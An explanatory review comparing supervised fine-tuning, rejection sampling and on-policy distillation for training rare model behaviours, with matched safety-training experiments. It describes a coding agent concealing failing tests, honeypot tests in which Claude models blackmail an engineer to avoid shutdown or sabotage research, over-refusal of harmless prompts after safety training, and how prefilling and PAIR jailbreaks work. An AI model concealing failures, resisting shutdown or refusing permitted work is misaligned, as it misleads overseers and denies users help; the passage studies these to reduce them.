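Weighted ensemble sampling looks for rare outputs under the original prompt by spending more samples on promising beginnings. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it from physical simulation to estimate how often a model produces harmful text. Suppose the coding agent has begun 16 reports, each with a weight of 1/16. The procedure pauses at a checkpoint and works as follows:

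1. A signal sorts the unfinished reports into groups. Say 2 look likely to lead to an admission and 14 do not.
2. The procedure draws 8 reports from each group, with replacement. The promising reports get copies, and some of the others disappear.
3. Each group keeps its total weight. The promising copies now have a weight of (2/16)/8 = 1/64 each, and the rest have 7/64 each.
4. The model continues all 16 reports under the original prompt until the next checkpoint. Copies of the same beginning diverge because the model samples each continuation separately.

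The final weights of the reports that contain an admission add up to an estimate of the admission rate. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased whatever signal sorts the reports, although a poor signal makes it noisier. The weights also stay valid if the developer later changes the definition of the behaviour, since every token comes from the original model.

In the first experiment, a 33-million-parameter model continued a children's story, and about 1 in 80,000 continuations was toxic. A set of 14,336 ordinary samples has an 84% chance of containing no toxic story. The best version of weighted ensemble sampling, which sorted the early text by the model's internal activations and the later text by a toxicity score, found none in 2.9% of runs. It was also about 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at estimating the probability of a toxic story. Compared with ordinary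 sampling, using the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient, and sorting randomly was 0.18 times as efficient.

Liu and colleagues used the method to measure rare behaviour, but a developer could in principle train on the weighted outputs it finds. The developer would not need to remove a prompt or calculate a ratio between two policies. However, many of the outputs would share a beginning, so 8 admissions copied from one report would be much less varied than 8 independent ones.

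The results with larger models are less encouraging for this use. For Llama-3.1-8B and three kinds of harmful request, the estimates were closer to the reference values than those of two competing methods, but the samples contained few additional harmful answers. Compared with ordinary sampling, the share of harmful answers rose from 2.6% to 2.9% for disinformation and from 0.25% to 0.6% for illegal goods, but fell from 3.8% to 2.3% for harassment. The coding agent could be harder still, because its decision to mention a failed test may come only in the last few lines, and a signal would have to detect it before then.

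## How this differs from imitating demonstrations and from training on a teacher's fixed outputs

SFT on admissions written by a person or another model makes the coding agent more likely to produce them, no matter how rarely it would have written them itself. SFT also changes the model in other ways, often more than reweighting does, and much of the research comparing the two measures these side effects.

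### SFT as a policy gradient with an implicit reward

SFT on a demonstration y* for prompt x follows the gradient of log π(y*|x). In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite this gradient as an average over the model's own outputs:

∇ log π(y*|x) = E[(1/π(y|x)) × 1[y = y*] × ∇ log π(y|x)], with y sampled from π.

Here 1[y = y*] equals 1 if y is the demonstration and 0 otherwise. The average multiplies each output's term by its probability π(y|x), which cancels the 1/π(y|x), and only the term for y* remains. The right-hand side is a policy gradient with a very sparse reward, since a correct answer in different words gets zero reward. The 1/π weight exactly offsets how rarely the model would sample the demonstration.

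The same identity applies to each token. Suppose a demonstration contains the words "One test still fails". The agent gives "test" a probability of 0.80 after "One", but gives "fails" only 0.01 after "still". In the one-parameter model used earlier, where the push is the slope with respect to the token's log-odds, the two tokens compare as follows:

| Token | Probability | Implicit weight (1/p) | Push from SFT (1 − p) | Push from sampling with a reward of 1 (p(1 − p)) |
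| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "test" | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| "fails" | 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

SFT pushes about five times as hard on "fails" as on "test", whereas sampling pushes about one-sixteenth as hard. This gives SFT an advantage when the behaviour is rare. A demonstration supplies a push of 0.99 without any rollouts, which matches what the exact log-probability objective gives at a success rate of 1%. But SFT pushes just as hard on every other token in the demonstration that the agent gives a low probability. If the demonstrations often open with "Heads-up", and the agent gives that word a probability of 0.01, the word also gets a push of 0.99.

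Wu and colleagues blame the 1/π weight for SFT's poor generalisation. Their alternative, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which gives the pushes in the last column. They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions, and DFT had a higher average score than SFT for every model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3% on five benchmarks before training, 23.6% after SFT and 37.2% after DFT. On AIME 2024, SFT lowered the model's accuracy from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%.

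Wu and colleagues also say that the weight makes gradients excessively large. That is true of the gradient with respect to a token's probability, but the gradient with respect to its log-odds never exceeds 1. The practical problem is more that SFT concentrates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. DFT avoids this by nearly ignoring those tokens, so it is a poor choice when the unlikely token is the one that matters, as "fails" is here.

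### Prefixes in fixed data and prefixes the model writes

A demonstration trains the model to predict each token from its prefix, the text before it. In use, the model continues prefixes it wrote itself, which can be quite different from those in the demonstrations. For example, if the person who wrote the admissions always reran the tests before reporting, every demonstrated report follows a fresh test log. But the coding agent sometimes stops right after its last edit, and no demonstration covers what it should report in that case.

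Small mistakes also add up. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the output somewhere the demonstrations don't cover, and the model never recovers. About a third of 400-token outputs then leave the demonstrated paths, and the average across all outputs is about 70 tokens off those paths. If the model always recovered at the next token, the average would be only 0.4. Lu calls this accumulation of mistakes compounding error and notes that it is worst for long outputs. Lu also cites earlier evidence that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

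On-policy methods train on the prefixes the student generates. In an example from Lu, a small Qwen3 model answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treats the question as arithmetic. A larger Qwen3 model scores the student's tokens and gives the heaviest penalties to those that begin the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from the text before it. The teacher's own correct solutions would be unlikely to contain these mistaken prefixes.

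Rejection-sampling fine-tuning falls between training on fixed outputs and training on the model's current samples, because its kept outputs initially match the prefixes the model produces but match them less closely as training changes the model. The experiments on forgetting give the best evidence of how much this mismatch matters.

### What models forget

Training a model on one task can damage its other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared forgetting under SFT and RL in four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on following instructions (IFEval), on general knowledge (MMLU) and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, on mathematics and on two sets of safety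 prompts. The SFT data were correct answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For the larger models, the changes in percentage points were:

| Model | Target task | SFT, gain on target | SFT, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain on target | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
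| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced clearly larger gains in instruction following, but it also caused more forgetting in every comparison. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the target task, even with more passes through the data.

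GRPO differs from SFT in more than its use of on-policy data, so Chen and colleagues removed its other features one at a time. Without the KL penalty, the trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, which doesn't compare rollouts within a group, usually learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little. This left on-policy data as the main explanation for why GRPO forgets so little.

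They then varied how fresh the training data were. In Self-SFT, the starting model wrote five answers per prompt, and the model trained for two epochs (passes through the data) on the correct ones. This is a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and it still caused severe forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. In Iterative-SFT, the current model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. For the two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, this matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task with little or no forgetting. SFT on outputs generated during a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. A developer therefore doesn't need new rollouts for every update, but one batch from the starting model is not enough.

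Chen and colleagues compared forgetting under the forward and reverse KL divergences, using bell curves to represent old and new abilities. When the model had one curve for each ability, minimising the reverse divergence moved the new curve and left the old one almost untouched, although it began to cause forgetting when the target was far from where the new curve started. When the model was a single curve, minimising the forward divergence preserved more of the old ability. This fits the usual intuition that SFT should keep old abilities better, because it minimises the forward divergence, which penalises a model for dropping anything the target distribution contains. But they think a language model is more like the model with two curves.

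### Staying close to the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with many settings for both SFT and GRPO. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their other abilities than the SFT models. They found the same pattern when training a robot-control model to pick up a can.

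The best predictor of forgetting was KL(original ‖ trained), measured on prompts from the new task. The closest study of it used a small image classifier that had to name any digit of the right parity, so "2" was a correct answer for a picture of an 8. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying clothes. For the language models, the figure was 71%. The size of the change in the network's weights was a much weaker predictor.

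They also used the digit task to test whether RL itself was necessary to limit forgetting. For each picture, they calculated which distribution over correct answers was closest to the original network's predictions, then ran SFT on labels drawn from that distribution. This network forgot less than the one trained with RL. A network trained by SFT on labels from an arbitrary rule, such as "0" for every even digit, forgot far more. In this experiment, the protection against forgetting therefore comes from using a target close to the original model, which SFT can also do if someone can construct the target.

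Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reweighting a model's samples to keep only the successes gives the closest distribution to the original, measured by KL(new ‖ original), that always succeeds. They also prove that repeated policy-gradient updates converge to the closest successful policy the model can represent, although the proof assumes a convex set of policies, which neural networks generally don't have. In the chemistry task, fresh rejection sampling behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, which used both good and bad answers from outside the model, behaved like SFT. The protection of old abilities therefore did not come from training on failures.

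The divergence predicted forgetting less reliably in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, where the correlation between the two was only 0.52. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on MMLU, Self-SFT produced a smaller divergence than ordinary SFT but more forgetting.

The rarity of a behaviour also limits how close the trained model can stay to the original. Raising a behaviour from 40% to 90% on a prompt requires a KL(original ‖ trained) of at least 0.75 nats, while raising it from 2% to 90% requires at least 2.2 nats. If divergence does drive forgetting, even the method that changes the model least should cause more forgetting in the second case, and its advantage over SFT may be smaller than these experiments suggest.

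### The same demonstrations used in two ways

SDFT, in which the self-distillation teacher sees a demonstration, combines demonstrations with on-policy training. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, compared it with SFT on the same demonstrations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three skills and measured six other abilities, including common sense, coding and instruction following:

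| Training | Chemistry | Other abilities | Tool use | Other abilities | Medicine | Other abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1% | 65.5% | 42.9% | 65.5% | 30.1% | 65.5% |
| SFT | 66.2% | 53.4% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 35.5% | 60.2% |
| DFT | 54.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 60.8% | 36.2% | 64.0% |
| SDFT | 70.2% | 64.5% | 70.6% | 65.4% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

SFT and SDFT differ by 4 to 7 points on the new skills, and mostly by more on retained abilities. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, likewise finds little difference between SFT and self-distillation in learning a single task. DFT retained more than SFT but learned much less chemistry, which had needed a large change from the starting model.

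The result could come from having a good teacher rather than from on-policy training, so Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on a fixed set of the same teacher's outputs. On tool use, this worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than SDFT, whether the student imitated the sampled text or the teacher's full probabilities. Training on the fixed set and SDFT both use a teacher with the same knowledge, so comparing them shows the effect of changing only the source of the prefixes.

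SDFT uses about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long. It also relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model was too weak at this and did better with SFT. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" that only made sense for the teacher. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens fixed this, but a developer who did so when training a model to refuse would lose the signal where refusals usually begin. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, because the method works poorly for large changes to how a model writes.

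### On-policy distillation at Thinking Machines

Lu ran experiments at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, to measure how much compute on-policy distillation saves. Qwen3-8B-Base first reached 60% on AIME 2024 through SFT on 400,000 outputs from a reasoning model. On-policy distillation from a stronger Qwen3 model then raised its score to 70% in about 150 updates, using roughly 77,000 prompts. Lu estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. The compute saving is 9-fold if the SFT data already exist and about 30-fold if the teacher still has to generate them. Both figures rely on extrapolating the SFT trend well beyond the data, and the distillation stage, which used little compute, started from a model that had already had a great deal of SFT.

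A second experiment used distillation to repair a model. Lu wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, which Qwen3-8B had never seen, and could still follow instructions. The scores, which Yiran tabulates in notes on the work, were:

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IF-eval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
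| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Qwen3-8B generated the chat answers in the mixture, and Lu found that these preserved its chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. In the last step, the original Qwen3-8B taught its altered copy, which almost fully recovered its instruction following and kept the new knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues tried the same repair after SFT on chemistry, where it raised the average for other abilities from 53.4% to 60.2%, still below the original 65.5%.

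Lu also ran SFT on a model's own unfiltered outputs. This ought to change nothing, because the expected gradient is zero:

Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0.

Yet the IF-eval score of Qwen3-32B fell. Lu attributes the drop to the fact that any finite batch differs a little from the distribution it came from, so the first update moves the model slightly at random. After that, the fixed outputs come from an earlier version of the model, and training becomes steadily more off-policy. A developer who collects one batch of good rollouts and trains on it for a long time can expect some of the same damage. On-policy distillation avoids this by repeatedly sampling from the current student and training it towards a fixed teacher.

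### Learning another model's way of reasoning

Training on a different model's outputs can do more harm than training on stale outputs from the same model. In experiments from 2026, researchers trained several Qwen3, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to ordinary chat prompts. The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some did much worse on competition mathematics, which requires long reasoning, although the training had nothing to do with mathematics. Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also made Qwen models worse, so weak teachers don't fully explain the harm.

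The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to the student adopting the teacher's way of reasoning, which it uses less well than its own. Qwen models, for example, normally lay out their mathematics with headings and formatted equations, but stopped after training on answers from a small Llama model. Starting a trained model's answer with text from its original version restored much of its accuracy. Fine-tuning on lists of random-looking numbers from the Llama model did much less harm than fine-tuning on its chat answers, even though the numbers were harder for the students to predict. This counts against a simple reading of the 1/π weight, in which tokens do damage just by being unlikely.

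A small amount of SFT on chat answers that the student had written before the training usually restored most of its mathematics score. Llama-3.3-70B recovered less fully when the researchers had updated all of its weights. RL on competition problems did not consistently help.

In one variation, the researchers told each model to talk like a pirate, collected its answers, and trained it on them without the instruction. These answers were off-policy, but the model had written them itself, and its abilities barely suffered except on IFEval, where some tasks directly penalise pirate talk. Sampling a rare behaviour by instructing the model to produce it may therefore harm the model's other abilities less than training on another model's demonstrations of the same behaviour.

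### What imitation can teach that reweighting cannot

Reweighting a model's own outputs can't teach it facts that never appear in them, so new information has to come from outside the model. Qwen3-8B could have produced facts from Thinking Machines' internal documents only by lucky guessing, however many rollouts were sampled, so Lu used ordinary next-token training to add them. Shenfeld and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, and it answered none of the questions correctly. SFT on questions and answers raised its accuracy to 80%. SDFT reached 89%, but only because the teacher saw the article and the answer.

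On-policy distillation from a larger model also struggles when the student starts too far from the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success: the two models must have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must offer abilities the student has not already met in training. A higher benchmark score alone is not enough. When the first condition fails, one remedy is to start with SFT on the teacher's outputs. Lu also puts SFT first, to give the student some probability of writing the new tokens, which on-policy training then builds on.

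### Supervised data that explains its reasons

The best evidence that SFT can teach good behaviour comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional workplace scenarios. In these "honeypots", the model has a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

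The first attempt was close to plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios like those in the test, sampled Claude's responses, and used a language model judge to keep about 10,000 in which Claude did not misbehave. Supervised fine-tuning on these responses lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used in RL worked even worse.

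Next they sampled responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, for instance to be transparent and to respect human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. The best set of instructions brought the rate down to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%. The actions in both datasets were equally good, but the instructed responses more often discussed the ethics of the choice, while many of the responses sampled without instructions never considered the harmful option.

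Filtering keeps the accepted responses in their original proportions, so a model that seldom explains its ethical reasons will produce training data with few such explanations. A developer can get more of them by also scoring the reasoning, or by changing the prompt, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

The third dataset, "difficult advice", was less like the test because the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Claude was instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and wrote a first response. A second copy of Claude, given the relevant section of the constitution, then rewrote that response. Only 3 million tokens of this data brought the honeypot rate to about 1%. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%.

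| Training data | How the text was made | Misalignment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, about 30 million tokens | Claude's own responses, filtered | 15% |
| Honeypots, about 29 million tokens | Sampled with added instructions, filtered | about 3% |
| Honeypots, about 85 million tokens | Sampled with added instructions, filtered | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, no final rewrite | Sampled with an added instruction | 19% |
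| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | Sampled with an added instruction, then rewritten | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents instead of conversations. Claude wrote imitation blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. After training on these documents and some general chat training, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model that had only the chat training. The 19% is not comparable with the figures in the table because the starting model and the test were different.

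The model trained on difficult advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour than models trained on either amount of honeypot data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents and of good chat data persisted through a later round of RL.

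It is less certain that the explanations caused the improvement, because the rewriting step could also have improved the responses in other ways, and removing it doesn't separate these effects. The study also doesn't cleanly compare imitation with training on a model's own outputs, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised much of the text it was then trained on. That text is on-model, like the pirate answers, so it probably avoids most of the harm that comes from another model's way of reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues used SFT mainly because it let them try many datasets quickly. They report that the same prompts had similar effects in RL when the reward matched the behaviour they wanted.

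## Matched experiments on refusal, sycophancy and safety warnings

Several groups have compared training on fixed answers with training on fresh rollouts as ways to make models refuse harmful requests, keep to a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, or warn about a hazard. Within each study, the methods mostly start from the same models and prompts, so differences in the results come largely from the training. However, the models already behaved well in anywhere from a quarter to nearly all of their answers before training. The results are therefore better evidence about making a fairly common behaviour reliable than about strengthening a rare one.

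### Refusals that the model writes for itself

Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals, and restoring them with SFT on another model's answers can make its reasoning worse, a loss researchers call the safety tax. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this loss by sampling the refusals from the model being trained. They added an instruction to each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model answered harmless prompts without the instruction. They filtered out unsafe answers with a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, then trained the model on the rest with the instruction removed.

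Lee and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, the models gave safe answers to between 33% and 74% of harmful test prompts, averaged over three benchmarks. When the models received the instruction, the classifier rejected at most 13% of their answers to harmful training prompts.

The main measure is a safety average, where lower is better. It combines the rates of harmful answers on the three benchmarks with the rate of refusals on harmless prompts from a fourth, XSTest. ThinkSafe lowered it from 19.6% to 4.5% for Qwen3-8B, and reasoning accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the safety average fell from 48.2% to 29.7%, and reasoning accuracy fell from 45.0% to 44.0%. Compared with five earlier methods, ThinkSafe had the best safety average on six of the seven models.

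Two further experiments show what the self-written reasoning contributes. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on refusals written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of similar size, its reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points. When Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the refusals but left it in the harmless answers, Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. Most models also became less safe, though Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer.

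As Shenfeld and colleagues proved, filtering a model's own outputs keeps the target as close to the original model as possible. Adding an instruction moves the target away, and Lee and colleagues prove that the extra KL divergence is at most

log(1 + V),

where V is the variance of π(y|x, c)/π(y|x) among the model's ordinary safe answers, divided by the square of its mean. V is zero if the instruction makes every safe answer more likely by the same factor. The quantity 1/(1 + V) is the effective sample size as a share of the samples. In the earlier example of 400-token outputs with a log-variance of 4, the bound is therefore 4 nats, and the actual divergence is 2.

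Lee and colleagues measured how predictable each method's training text was under the original model, rather than estimating V. ThinkSafe's text was the most predictable, but refusals can be predictable simply because they vary little.

### Filtering without the instruction

To test whether the instruction was necessary, Lee and colleagues also sampled five answers per prompt without it. They kept a prompt only if all five answers were safe, then trained on one of the five. After training, Qwen3-8B's safety average was 21.3%, slightly worse than before.

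This filter is far stricter than ordinary rejection sampling. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the prompt passes the filter with probability p⁵, which is 59% for p = 0.9, 3% for p = 0.5 and about three in a billion for p = 0.02. The model therefore trained mostly on prompts it already handled well. A filter that kept any safe answer would retain a prompt with a 2% chance of a safe answer about 10% of the time. The experiment shows that the strict filter fails, but it does not show how well ordinary rejection sampling would have worked.

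### ThinkSafe against GRPO and on-policy self-distillation

On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with two methods that sample fresh rollouts. GRPO used eight rollouts per prompt and rewarded answers based on the classifier's estimate that they were safe and on correct formatting. In on-policy self-distillation, the frozen teacher received the refusal instruction only on harmful prompts.

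| Training | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning accuracy | Hours, including data generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

The version with a KL term changes only the loss on harmless prompts, where it trains the model to match the original model's full token probabilities. This seems to protect reasoning with little downside.

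A shortage of safe answers doesn't explain GRPO's weaker result. The model initially answered 37% of harmful test prompts safely. If that rate held for every training prompt, only about one in 40 groups of eight answers would contain no safe answer. If the rate were 2%, about 85% of groups would contain none. The experiment therefore did not test GRPO at the low rates where theory predicts it to be weakest.

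### OPSA: the same prompts with fresh rollouts

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that ThinkSafe still incurs part of the safety tax because its training answers are fixed. Their method, OPSA, applies on-policy self-distillation to safety. The frozen teacher gets an extra instruction, which for harmful prompts is to refuse and for harmless ones is to help without disclaimers.

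The experiments compared three training methods on five models. Every run updated all parameters and used prompts from the same set of 40,000. SafeChain used fixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter teacher, ThinkSafe used fixed answers from the model itself, and OPSA used fresh rollouts. The safety score in the table is 100 minus the average of five rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusals of harmless prompts, so higher is better.

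| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts before training | Safety: SafeChain | Safety: ThinkSafe | Safety: OPSA | Reasoning: before | Reasoning: SafeChain | Reasoning: ThinkSafe | Reasoning: OPSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 34% | 71.0 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51% | 75.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 79.3 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
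| R1-Distill-1.5B | 27% | 68.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 45% | 78.9 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

On average, OPSA beat ThinkSafe by 4.00 points in safety and 3.04 in reasoning. Its average reasoning score was within half a point of the untrained models' average. More than half of the reasoning gain over ThinkSafe came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval, while the gains on the two mathematics benchmarks were only 0.9 and 1.5 points. For every method, Fu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best safety score, so the safety figures are somewhat inflated.

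OPSA's safety advantage over ThinkSafe was largest for the model with the lowest starting rate of safe answers and smallest for the one with the highest. This may be because fresh rollouts help more with weakly supported behaviours. But the two models with the lowest rates are also the smallest, and Qwen3-8B had little room to improve on ThinkSafe. The closest case to a rare behaviour is R1-Distill-1.5B on HarmBench, where safe answers rose from 12% to 60% with ThinkSafe and to 75% with OPSA.

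All five models refused more harmless prompts after OPSA, with average refusal rates rising from at most 1.7% to between 4% and 12%. Four of the models still refused fewer harmless prompts than they did with ThinkSafe. Qwen3-1.7B refused more, at 11.9% compared with 4.6%, and it refused a fifth of the prompts on one of the two harmless benchmarks. Its rate of harmful answers was 3.9% with OPSA and 13.8% with ThinkSafe, so some of the extra safety came from refusing more prompts of every kind.

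With a tenth of the prompts, OPSA still outperformed ThinkSafe by 8.3 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 5.5 on R1-Distill-1.5B. In another test on these two models, Fu and colleagues varied the number of harmful prompts from 8 to 128 and the ratio of harmless to harmful prompts. OPSA did better in 46 of 48 comparisons.

To explain the advantage, they compared the teacher's token probabilities with the student's on 500 answers by the untrained Qwen3-0.6B. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens, especially at openings such as "Sure" and "Here" and at formatting marks that begin a structured answer. OPSA reduced this difference more than ThinkSafe did. This is weak evidence about the cause, because OPSA trains directly on the difference from this teacher and ThinkSafe doesn't.

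### Prefilled openings and rewritten requests

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's output. Fu and colleagues began the model's reasoning with a sentence agreeing to give clear instructions. They also used PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request using the target's answers and a judge's scores. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

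| Model | Prefilling: before training | Prefilling: ThinkSafe | Prefilling: OPSA | PAIR: before training | PAIR: ThinkSafe | PAIR: OPSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 49.5% | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 3.8% | 0% | 41.3% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 29.8% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2% | 14.3% | 3.6% | 48.8% | 34.8% | 25.8% |
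| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 20.5% |

Two models trained with OPSA resisted every attack that prefilled the opening of their answer. This is probably because many of the student's early rollouts begin by agreeing to help, and the teacher then scores what follows. Training therefore covers how to refuse after starting to comply, whereas ThinkSafe's harmful-prompt examples come from a model already told to refuse. But the test used only one opening, with three answers to each of 159 requests. On Qwen3-8B, one attack succeeded against ThinkSafe and none against OPSA.

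OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe against PAIR on three of the five models. The attacker was Mistral-7B, a small model that Fu and colleagues chose to fit their hardware, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often against both methods. OPSA also did worse on average against human-written jailbreak templates on both R1-Distill models. On Qwen3-8B, each attempt with these templates succeeded only 1.4% of the time after ThinkSafe and 0.7% after OPSA. But when each request was tried 339 times, at least one attempt succeeded for 91% of requests after ThinkSafe and 62% after OPSA.

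### Choosing a context by its teacher flip rate

A refusal instruction is useful as privileged context only if it changes what the teacher does. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts that the frozen model answers unsafely without the context and safely with it. They calculate it before any training, on responses generated by taking the model's most likely token at each step. GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions that varied in strictness, length and framing. The instruction that Fu and colleagues chose told the model that its "only allowed action is to refuse" and that it could not offer a safer version of the request or discuss the topic academically.

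To test whether the flip rate predicts results, the researchers trained three models with each of three instructions, using 96 harmful prompts and varying numbers of harmless ones. Each cell lists the values in order from the weakest instruction to the strongest.

| Model | Teacher flip rate | Safety score after training | Refusals of harmless WildBenign prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11%, 71%, 78% | 64.2, 81.9, 84.4 | 0.3%, 25%, 24% |
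| Qwen3-1.7B | 19%, 58%, 66% | 78.6, 87.3, 88.4 | 0%, 9%, 19% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9%, 35%, 54% | 61.0, 70.5, 73.0 | 4%, 17%, 17% |

In each model, instructions with higher flip rates went with fewer harmful answers, a perfect rank correlation. But with only three instructions, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six, and the instructions rank the same way in all three models, so the models aren't independent tests. The clearest result is that an instruction with a very low flip rate teaches little.

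Fu and colleagues also say that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate, but their averages show a large rise from the weakest instruction to the other two. The flip rate counts only harmful prompts, so an instruction that makes the teacher refuse everything can score very well. The flip rate also can't exceed the share of prompts that the model gets wrong without help, which makes comparisons between models misleading.

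A developer could use the same measure for the coding agent by counting the prompts on which the instruction "report every failing test" makes the agent admit a failure it would otherwise conceal. Separately counting how often the agent reports failures when every test has passed would show whether the instruction also causes false admissions.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies trained Qwen3-0.6B in two ways: on a fixed set of self-written refusals, and with on-policy self-distillation, which uses fresh rollouts. Fu and colleagues found that fresh rollouts raised safety by 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues found a gain of less than one point, and training took about 12 times as long, so they consider ThinkSafe, which uses the fixed refusals, the better trade-off.

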